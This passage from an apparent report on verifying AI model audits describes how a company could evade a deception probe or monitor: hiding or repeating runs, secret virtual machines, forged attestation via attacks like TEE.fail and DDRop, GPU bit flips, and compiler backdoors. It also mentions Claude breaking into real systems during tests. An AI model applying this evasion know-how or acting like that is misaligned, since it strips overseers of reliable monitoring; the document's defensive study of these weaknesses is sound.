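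The more serious problem is that the company chooses the records. If it submits a log with fabricated scores, the box will review that log. Under the proposal, a human auditor first goes into the company, finds out where the records come from, connects the box directly to that source, and returns periodically to check that the connection is still in place. The box can then repeat the same review every week between visits, but someone outside the company has to know the company's systems well enough to notice when the connection no longer reaches the right records.

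### Reviewing the code and reaching agreement

The trials are good evidence that attested runs are feasible, even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Much of the effort now goes into deciding what to run. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the 2024 pilot from start to finish. Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner report that running the evaluation took under two hours, so the two accounts may cover different steps.

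That was for five rows of data and a model that wasn't confidential. After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues again identified legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead. Reviewing the code for an interpretability audit could take longer still. The vLLM-lens developers say that adding a new kind of hook means editing the plugin's source code. Each edit changes the measurement, so both sides would have to review and approve the new version before the auditor could continue. This is especially inconvenient because interpretability researchers often decide what to measure next after seeing the last result.

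Participants in the 2024 pilot asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. A standard inspection program might serve a similar purpose. If independent experts reviewed it once and published its measurement, later auditors could rely on their review and negotiate only the model, layer, probe and threshold. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the results will inform voluntary standards.

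Better tools won't help if companies decline to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside access to model internals was still "highly limited". In every OpenMined deployment that Beers and Toner studied, the owner of the system could reject any question a researcher proposed, so an AI company in that position could refuse to run a deception probe. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to allow important research they would otherwise turn down.

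## Evidence that no run escaped inspection

A company that agrees to run a deception probe can still choose which runs to disclose to the auditor. It could process the 371 dialogues in an attested virtual machine, with the right model and probe, and do something different in another virtual machine. The evidence described so far wouldn't reveal this, because each rerun, proof or signed report covers only one run.

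Gloria Z describes a simple way to escape inspection. After an auditor has checked a confidential virtual machine, the operator can start a second one on the same hardware, with a different model or no monitoring. The two machines are isolated from each other, so software in the first can't detect the second.

The company could also repeat the audit and publish only the best result. A probe gives nearly the same score each time it reads a fixed dialogue, so this works better if the model writes part of the text or the company can try several versions of the model. If each run has a 10% chance of producing no flags, the chance of at least one clean result in n independent runs is

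1 − 0.9^n

which is about 90% for 22 runs. The company could publish the clean run with a genuine attestation and never mention the others.

### How much can be hidden

Gloria Z wrote about this problem during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how countries could verify limits on AI development. In one common approach, companies declare what they use their chips for, and an auditor checks that the declarations are accurate, follow the rules and are complete. To check completeness, the auditor needs an upper bound on the computing power the declarations leave out.

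Even a low limit may not be low enough. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the company hides 1% of them:

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty is 10^24 operations. The calculation assumes the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would need about 290 days.

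An inspection run is easier to hide than a training run because it uses far less computing power. Putting 371 dialogues of 512 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 3 × 10^15 operations, or three seconds on a GPU that performs 10^15 operations per second. Measuring a data center's total computation might therefore reveal a secret training run, but it won't reveal an audit that the company ran and discarded.

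### Accidental gaps

Companies can also miss runs by accident. Anthropic's first search for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems overlooked a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them only while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanning them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

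The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the search well. A search with a 30% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 24% of the time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much longer gap. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of classifier results would have revealed the problem, but testing the classifiers on known answers would not have if they worked properly everywhere else.

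### Chained entries and transparency logs

One way to make omissions visible is to number the runs and include the hash of each log entry in the next:

e_n = H(n, record_n, e_(n−1))

If the company deletes run 17, the numbers jump from 16 to 18. If it renumbers the later runs to close the gap, all their hashes change. The changed hashes expose the deletion only if someone outside the company has kept a recent hash. Otherwise, the company can rebuild the rest of the chain in moments. It can also delete the latest entries without leaving a gap, unless an outsider already has their hashes.

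A transparency log lets outsiders make these checks. Its operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs and publishes the root. To confirm that a run is in the log, the auditor uses a few neighboring hashes to check the run's record against that root, as with the committed activations described earlier.

The auditor can also check that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries and a root of R₄ last week, and now has eight. The new root should be

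R₈ = H(R₄, h₅₋₈)

where h₅₋₈ is the combined hash of the four new entries. The auditor, who has kept R₄, asks for h₅₋₈ and does the calculation. If the operator has changed or removed an old entry, the result won't match R₈. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent witnesses need to compare the roots they receive.

Transparency logs already work well for the certificates that identify websites. Browsers such as Chrome reject most certificates without evidence that they were submitted to public logs, so an attacker who obtains a false certificate has to make it public to use it. Gloria Z suggests that attested AI software could regularly add a summary of its work to a transparency log.

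A company can keep an inspection run secret and leave it out of the log. An auditor can check that a known run is in the log, but can't use the log to discover a run the company never entered.

### Registering an audit before it runs

Medical research has a similar problem with unfavorable results going unpublished. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. An AI company could likewise register an audit in a transparency log. The entry would contain hashes of the model, probe and dialogues, the threshold, the number of planned runs and a deadline for the result. If the deadline passed without a result, anyone could see that it was missing.

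If the model writes text during the audit, the registration should also fix the random seed. Otherwise, the company could try many seeds and report the one that gave the fewest flags. The two sides could each contribute a random number to the seed, as the bank and customer do in ExpProof.

Registration alone wouldn't stop the company from running the audit 22 times before the deadline. To prevent that, the auditor could encrypt the dialogues and keep the key on a separate server. The server would release the key to one attested machine, which would hold it only in memory and sign a single result. If the company restarted the machine to try again, the machine would have to request the key a second time, and the auditor would see that request.

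The company could still test different versions of the model on its own dialogues beforehand and register whichever did best. The auditor would also need evidence that the registered model is the one the company uses.

### No output without an inspection

A monitor on live traffic can use the same principle as the browsers. If the software that releases replies requires a signed inspection result for each one, the company can't skip the inspection and still serve the user. The software would also check that the result contains that reply's hash, so the company couldn't attach a clean score from another conversation.

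In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites a hardware example called TrustGuard, a small trusted device that sits between an ordinary processor and the outside world. It repeats the processor's arithmetic, checks the data in memory by a separate method, and holds each output until every step that produced it has passed these checks. The designers' prototype has only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which may be short enough to prove correct mathematically.

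This approach works only if every output has to pass through the check. A check on Claude's public service would have missed the 133 million exchanges on the feedback platforms, and it would also miss a secret run whose results stay inside the company. Every reply also has to wait for its score, so a slow probe would delay the whole service.

### Matching declared work against physical capacity

An auditor can also look for hidden work by measuring the hardware. The company declares its workloads, and the auditor compares the total with the chips' capacity, the data center's power use and its network traffic. Training and ordinary use of a model leave different patterns in power and traffic, so Gloria Z suggests these measurements could help expose false declarations. A company might overstate the size of its declared jobs to cover for hidden ones, which the auditor could catch by recomputing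 a random sample.

If each GPU draws 700 watts, the 100 hidden GPUs use 70 kilowatts of the data center's 7 megawatts. To notice them, the auditor would have to predict the data center's power use from the declared work to within about 1%. Performance counters on the chips could give more detail, but an attack called CounterSEVeillance uses such counters to extract secrets from protected machines.

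The verifier can also test what a machine has in its memory by asking for a quick calculation that uses a random part of the declared model's weights. If the weights are elsewhere, the answer should arrive late. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Another test would be to fill the memory with random data and check whether it is all still there. If it is, there would be no room for a hidden model. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours.

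Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems without a settled solution, and expects it to be difficult even in a data center the auditor knows about.

### Recording all the traffic

Cankaya's 2026 proposal, also from MIRI, starts from server traffic instead of the company's declarations. Equipment records everything that enters or leaves a group of servers, and the operator must be able to explain it. The system is meant for an agreement between rival governments that don't trust each other's chips.

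The servers can communicate with the outside only through a link with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A fused glass fiber splits the tap's outgoing signal, so the operator sees the same hashes and can confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which requests.

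Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated facility inside the data center. The facility has at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the model's computation and looks for violations. A verdict leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the verifier learns little beyond which hashes passed.

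An operator that can't produce traffic that matches a hash has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be cheating or a technical fault. Cankaya points out that the system won't deter cheating if the operator can always blame a malfunction. But the agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every bug as a violation.

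In the running example, if a company ran the audit 22 times and sent the dialogues in separately each time, the tap would record 22 sets of dialogues. The company could avoid this by storing the dialogues inside the monitored group and repeating the runs there, but it would still need to get the results out.

Random sampling would probably miss a few extra runs of an audit. Cankaya considers a system of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, where a verifier checks a sample using zkLLM's cryptographic proofs. With 100 GPUs producing proofs, the verifier could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, but that could still include almost 5 million requests a day. To find a few repeated audits, an auditor would do better to ask for all the traffic from the relevant servers during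 the audit period.

Many of the parts exist, at least as prototypes, but the complete system does not:

| Part | What exists | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices at the Deutsche Börse stock exchange | Copying the fastest links between AI servers at a realistic cost |
| Hashing traffic at full speed | Research designs | A commercial product |
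| Removing hidden messages from network packets | A prototype on a programmable switch | A version built into fixed hardware |
| Repeating a model's computation exactly | A proof of concept on Qwen3 4B | An efficient version |
| The isolated facility | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | Secure installation, power supply and operation |
| Blocking leaks through radio waves and power lines | Specialized shielding and filters | Cheap versions suitable for mass production |

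Researchers also don't know how much of a data center's outgoing traffic an operator could fully explain. Some of that traffic is unrelated to running models.

The last row of the table matters because a company could smuggle data past the tap. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would severely restrict a large secret workload, but 371 probe scores of 16 bits each total only about 6,000 bits. Even at 100 bits per second, the company could leak them all in a minute.

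One reader of Cankaya's working draft objected that the proposal still depends on a chip-tracking system that both sides trust, because a government and its companies could build a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it outside the proposal, and expects the solutions to be more political than technical.

### What outside reviewers can see

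Selective reporting can also affect an outsider's judgment of a company's monitoring as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. The public version has redactions, but METR reviewed one section using the internal version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

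The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't check whether Anthropic had left relevant problems out of that version too. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither.

METR had much more access for two assessments published in November. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

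METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that something is missing. Some entries are vague because a clearer description would have revealed what Anthropic had asked METR to withhold.

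## When the chip or its maker cannot be trusted

An auditor who accepts an attestation report assumes that nobody else has the chip's signing key and that the chip signs only true measurements. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams broke one or both assumptions on current servers, usually with cheap equipment and brief physical access to the machine.

### Forged reports from genuine servers

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security firm disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report recovering attestation keys from Intel servers whose status was fully trusted and up to date. Their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000.

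The team could use a key from one machine to sign reports for software running unprotected on any computer. It also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads outside any protected environment. It didn't need a GPU's key for this, because it could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as its own. An auditor relies on the processor's report to show that the GPU belongs to the same server, so a forged processor report makes the GPU's report much less useful.

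A company with such a key could skip the deception probe, invent 371 low scores, and sign a report containing the approved program's measurement and the auditor's nonce. The signature, measurement and nonce would all pass the auditor's checks.

A month earlier, researchers from the same two universities had announced a related attack called WireTap, and a separate team had announced another, Battering RAM. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security* (2025) reports that WireTap reads data protected by Intel's SGX, while Battering RAM can also alter data and works on AMD's SEV-SNP too. According to The Hacker News (2025), an insider at a cloud company could use Battering RAM to compromise attestation and insert backdoors into protected workloads. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5, which current servers use.

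The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, is more worrying for an auditor. It made a genuine Intel processor sign a report that contained another program's measurement. The researchers had launched the targeted virtual machine themselves, as a company under audit would. The attacker first installs a device, which takes minutes and whose parts cost $159, and then works entirely in software. Intel's stronger memory protection mode does not prevent this forgery.

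| Attack | Systems affected | What the researchers gained | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Protected data | Physical |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | The ability to read and alter protected data | Physical, for a short time |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys, and other keys in use on AMD machines | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
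| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, a false measurement with a valid signature | One short visit, plus control of the server's software |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Altered memory and forged attestation reports | Control of the server's software |

The last attack in the table does not require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can forge valid AMD reports. Another software attack, *SKYFALL*, reads data from AMD's confidential virtual machines but does not forge reports. Chip makers can often block software attacks with new firmware, and an auditor can then reject reports from older versions. Physical attacks are harder to block. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors, and they expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable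 future.

### What the chip makers replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope, so it doesn't promise to protect against them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both companies had responded to Battering RAM the same way. Nvidia's position is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia acknowledged the issue after the researchers told it about TEE.fail in June 2025.

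The security expert Bruce Schneier finds the makers' position unsatisfactory, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. Their selling point is that customers don't have to trust the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers.

The chipmakers' position is easier to defend if the customer trusts the provider to guard its buildings and mainly wants protection from a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator working remotely. Confidential computing is still useful for that. But an auditor who relies on attestation to check the owner of the machines needs a guarantee that Intel and AMD say they don't offer.

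### Memory errors on GPUs

Attackers can corrupt a GPU's memory without physical access to the machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program causes errors in memory that it has no permission to change. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to show this on an Nvidia GPU, in *GPUHammer*, and they used the errors to make AI models less accurate.

One wrong bit can be enough to change an inspection result. The probe in the running example has weights (1, −0.5, 2). If an error flips the bit that stores the sign of the last weight, 2 becomes −2 and the score becomes

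(1)(0.8) + (−0.5)(−1.2) + (−2)(0.5) − 1 = −0.6

The dialogue should have scored 1.4, but it no longer gets flagged. If the program hashed the weights when it loaded them, the attestation would still match, because the error came later. Hashing the weights again after the run would catch an error that was still there, and a rerun on another machine would probably catch one that had disappeared.

In 2026, three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, went further and took control of the host computer. Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the first two worked only if a feature that limits which memory a device can reach was off, as it is by default. GPUBreach worked even with the feature on.

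Nvidia's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The version on these GPUs can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. If three or more are wrong, it may change the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. The earlier attacks caused so few errors that two rarely fell in the same block, so ECC stopped them.

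ECC did not stop the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, the attack produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 errors per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation GPUs, at least 95 times as many as the best earlier attack. The researchers tested only one of the four, an RTX A6000, with ECC on, because the other three belonged to a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn it on. On the A6000, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which crashed the GPU, and took control of the host.

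These results may not apply to the GPUs that run the largest models. Data center GPUs such as the H100 use HBM, a different type of memory. The tests found no errors on the one HBM card, an A30, or on several newer cards with other memory. The team suggests that these cards may not be vulnerable, or may be vulnerable only to a more sophisticated attack. According to OSG (2026), a security notice for research computing centers, Nvidia still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete defense, and suggests data center GPUs where security matters most.

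The owner of a GPU has easier ways than Rowhammer to change a probe's weights, so Rowhammer is a bigger concern when several parties share the hardware. The attacker only needs permission to run programs on the GPU, which another customer might have, or an AI agent that the company allows to run its own GPU code.

### When the audited company owns the machines

Most discussions of physical attacks are about intruders. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, people who tamper with parts in transit, and governments that compel access. All of them have to get into a data center, avoid notice and leave the customer's service running.

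A company under audit may face none of these obstacles. If it owns the servers, it can move one to a private lab, practice on identical machines, and spend months on the work. The attacks also require control of the operating system and the hypervisor, which its staff have. Gloria Z considers this kind of key extraction relatively easy in a treaty between states, where the inspected side has the chips.

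The risk is lower if the company rents its servers from a cloud provider with no stake in the audit, because the company would have to bribe or deceive the provider's staff. Auditors have to place more trust in a large AI company that runs its own cloud, as Google did in its pilot with outside evaluators.

The chip maker can cheat without visiting the server. As Gloria Z points out, anyone who can certify a chip's keys can produce valid reports without having a chip. A government could secretly order a maker to do this, and nothing in the reports would reveal it. Gloria Z therefore doubts that rival countries would accept a system in which all the makers are based in one of those countries.

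### Guarded buildings and approved chips

The simplest defense is to keep the company away from the hardware. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from particular chips known to be in one. For an audit, the server could sit in a locked room with cameras and seals that both sides control.

Attestation alone can't show that the auditor is connected to the server in that room. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so the user verifies a legitimate server but sends encrypted data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.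 The problem affects Meta's system for WhatsApp, among others.

Measuring how quickly a server replies gives only a rough location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a server that answers within a millisecond must be less than about 150 kilometers away. That could confirm which city the server is in, but not whether it is inside the locked room.

A list of approved chips is more precise but depends on each chip's history. If the company had a chip in its lab for an afternoon before the chip went into the guarded room, the company could already have the chip's key, which would still work. To avoid this, a neutral party could buy the chips and guard them from delivery until disposal. This is practical for an audit that uses one or two servers, but much less so for a monitor that runs on all of a company's servers. The company would also have to trust the guards, who could use the same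 attacks to steal its model weights.

### Attestation from several makers

Repeating an inspection on hardware from several makers, as the *Attestable Audits* team suggested, makes a false result harder to produce but the weights easier to steal. Suppose there are three makers, the auditor accepts the result only if all the runs agree, and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each maker's protection, independently of the others. A false result would require breaking all three:

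0.1³ = 0.001

To steal the weights, an attacker would need to break only one:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

Using three makers would cut the chance of a false result from 10% to 0.1%, but raise the chance of a leak from 10% to about 27%. The auditor would welcome this trade-off, but the company probably wouldn't. If the weights are already public, a leak would do the company little harm, so the method is much more attractive.

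It is also too optimistic to assume that the makers' protections fail independently. TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD, which had made similar compromises to protect the large memories of modern servers. An attacker who had learned to break one therefore needed much less work to break the other. The auditor would also need a tolerance for rounding differences between GPUs.

One compromise would keep the weights on one system and send only the activations to the others, which would repeat the probe's arithmetic. This would take less compute and would catch a false score, but it wouldn't show whether the activations came from the right model.

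### Open designs and keys that nobody chose

Outsiders would have less reason to worry about hidden flaws if they could read a chip's design. OpenTitan is an open design for a small security chip that checks a computer's software as the computer starts. Caliptra is a similar open design that chip makers can build into larger processors. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, such as Chromebooks.

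Open security chip designs cover the circuitry that holds keys and measures software, which is small enough for people to review thoroughly. They don't cover the billions of transistors that run the model, or the server's main memory. An attacker could alter the inspection program's memory after the security chip has reported the correct measurement at startup.

Reading the design also doesn't show that the factory followed it. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors that could weaken a random number generator without changing the visible wiring. A year later, another team found a way to see such changes with an electron microscope. This requires taking the chip apart, so it can show that a sample chip is sound, but not that the one in the server is.

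Another way to deal with the factory knowing the keys is to have each chip generate its own. Tiny variations in manufacturing make some memory cells start up as 0 and others as 1, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. A circuit called a physically unclonable function turns this pattern into a key. It corrects the few cells that change between startups, so the chip can produce the same key each time without storing it. The maker doesn't choose the key and need not keep a copy.

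Someone still has to record which public key belongs to which chip. If the maker does this alone, it can add a key that belongs to no chip. Representatives of both sides could instead record the key together when the chip arrives. This would make it harder for the maker to forge reports, but it wouldn't have stopped the 2025 attacks. TEE.fail recovered keys from working machines, and a key derived from physical variation could be just as exposed once the processor uses it.

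### A sealed enclosure around the chip

A more ambitious proposal would redesign the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure. A second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything outside. The guarantee processor could examine all data going in and out, see some of the AI chip's internal state, and sign statements about what the AI chip had done.

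If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased its secrets, including the signing key. The mechanism could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many tiny fuses. The design would be open source, and all the parties would monitor the supply chain to their own satisfaction.

This directly addresses the problem of ownership, because the company could keep the machine in its own building without being able to reach the memory. It might also suit an inspection, where the auditor could use the guarantee processor to record the hash of each dialogue going in and each score coming out. To confirm that the score came from the right activation, the processor would need access to the right part of the AI chip's state or enough time to repeat some of the computation.

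The main weakness is that the complete device doesn't exist. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and say several technical problems remain. The enclosure has to withstand attacks by a state that has the device and plenty of time, which is a much harder test than today's servers face. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building in protection against physical attacks. The work seems to concern AMD's Versal chips, not the server processors that run confidential virtual machines.

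The guarantee processor would also need software updates, perhaps every three months. Whoever approved the updates could change what the device reported. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could share the power to approve them. Each state would still need to check the new software before approving it, and the compilers and computers it used for the check could be compromised.

### Thompson's compiler

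Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson explained how someone could use a compiler to hide a backdoor in a program without it appearing in any source code.

The first step is to change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The login program's source code looks clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the change.

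A new version of a compiler is often compiled with the old one. The second step is therefore to make the compiler recognize its own source code and add both changes to the program file it produces. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source code. From then on, the source code of the compiler and the login program is clean, but the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every login program it compiles and both changes to every new copy of itself.

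Someone could use the same trick on an inspection tool. A doctored compiler could recognize the probe's code and add an instruction that lowers any score above 1 to 1, so nothing is ever flagged. The auditor could read the source code of the probe, the hook and the compiler without finding anything wrong. A reproducible build wouldn't help if everyone used the same doctored compiler.

Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. He added that an attacker could do the same to other tools, down to a processor's microcode, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels.

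### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

David A. Wheeler developed a practical defense called diverse double-compiling, which shows whether a compiler's program file matches its source code. He first published the method in 2005 and gave a formal proof in his 2009 doctoral dissertation.

Let s be the source code of the compiler under suspicion, and let a be its installed program file. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, preferably one that other people developed independently. The tester compiles s with T, and then uses the result to compile s again:

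a₁ = T(s)

a₂ = a₁(s)

Finally, the tester checks whether a₂ is identical to a. The first result, a₁, will usually differ from a, because two compilers rarely translate the same code into the same instructions. But a₁ should behave as s specifies, so it should translate s the same way an untampered version of a would.

| Step | If a is honest | If a contains a hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Compile s with a | The result is a | The result is also a, because the change copies itself |
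| Compile s with T to get a₁ | a₁ behaves as s specifies | a₁ behaves as s specifies, without the change |
| Compile s with a₁ to get a₂ | a₂ is identical to a | a₂ lacks the change, so it differs from a |

The first step checks that the compiler can reproduce itself exactly. A doctored compiler also passes this check, so the second compiler is necessary.

The method assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, as in a reproducible build. It also assumes that T translates s correctly and contains no hidden change that affects this test, though T can have other bugs or even a backdoor aimed at something else. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must not interfere either. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers, or the equipment they run on, in a compatible way to defeat the test. Repeating the test with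 several different compilers and computers makes this harder.

Wheeler used the method on tcc, a small C compiler, and later on GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. For GCC, the second compiler came from Intel. The method also detected a known hidden change in a Lisp compiler. When Wheeler first tested tcc, the files did not match, and he traced the differences to ordinary bugs. A mismatch therefore calls for investigation but doesn't prove an attack.

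A match shows only that the program file corresponds to the source code. If the source code itself contains a backdoor, the two will match, so somebody still has to read the source code.

An auditor could use this method on the open-source compilers that build an inference engine. It would be much harder to use on the compiler that produces the GPU's final instructions, because Nvidia does not publish that compiler's source code. The method also can't test the GPU itself, because a working chip can't be quickly compared with its design the way two program files can be compared byte by byte.

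### How nuclear inspectors handled the same problem

Arms control experts have worked for decades on measuring instruments that neither side fully trusts. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency studied how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a nuclear weapon. The plutonium's radiation would show this, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the weapon's design.

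They developed instruments with an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation, and a computer in a shielded box compares the results with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The only output is a red or green light for each test. The weakness is that it would be easy to build a box that always shows green. An attested inspection that keeps the activations secret and releases only a count of flags follows the same principle and has the same weakness.

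The host country, which owns the weapon, therefore has to certify that the instrument is safe and won't leak secrets. The inspectors have to authenticate it, which means confirming that it measures correctly and that nobody has modified it. Each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument before it is used, and the host usually is. The host also won't let the inspectors take the instrument home afterwards, because the instrument may have stored secret data.

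Designing the instrument jointly helps, since both sides know what every part should do. The inspectors can also test it on ordinary radioactive sources with known properties, just as an auditor can test a probe on dialogues with known scores. But neither step rules out a hidden switch that the host could use during the real measurement.

Random selection deals with this more directly. The host provides several identical instruments, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and others to take away and dismantle. Suppose the host provides ten, and the inspectors use one and dismantle three. If the host has doctored two, the chance that the inspectors use a doctored one and find nothing wrong with the three they dismantle is

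(2/10) × (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) ≈ 0.13

Doctoring any other number would give the host a lower chance of success. If it doctored two, there would also be a 53% chance that at least one of them ended up among the three. A country with a lot to lose would probably find these odds unattractive, provided the inspectors can recognize a doctored instrument when they take it apart.

Simple electronics make that easier. In a joint project that began in 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway built an information barrier from components that both sides could examine. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser went further and built a measuring device around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple II. They describe it in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

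The 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its circuits from photographs. When its designers made the chip, nobody expected it to measure nuclear warheads, so they had no reason to include a backdoor for that purpose. Buyers can also get old chips from many sellers, which makes it difficult for one country to tamper with all of them. Inspectors would still have to examine a sample, because someone could sell them modern imitations.

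### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, more than 20 million times as many as a 6502. Inspectors could pick ten H100s at random and dismantle three, but they would have little chance of finding a small, deliberate change. Random selection would still make it harder to target an auditor. If the auditor bought ordinary GPUs from several sellers, the company couldn't easily tamper with them in advance, and the maker wouldn't know which ones to modify. Random selection would not protect against a backdoor in every chip.

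AI auditors also have a harder measurement problem than nuclear inspectors. Plutonium emits radiation whatever software the host country runs, so inspectors can measure it with their own instruments. A model's activations exist only while a chip is computing them, so if the company's chip produces false numbers, the auditor has no independent signal to measure. Running the model on the auditor's own chips would solve this, but the company would have to hand over its weights.

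Gloria Z argues that another reason AI agreements are significantly harder to verify than nuclear ones is that dangerous models don't necessarily require rare, detectable materials, and anyone with the weights can copy them or move them across a border. Inspectors can seal and count the warheads they inspect, but a company can inspect one copy of a model and use a modified copy elsewhere.

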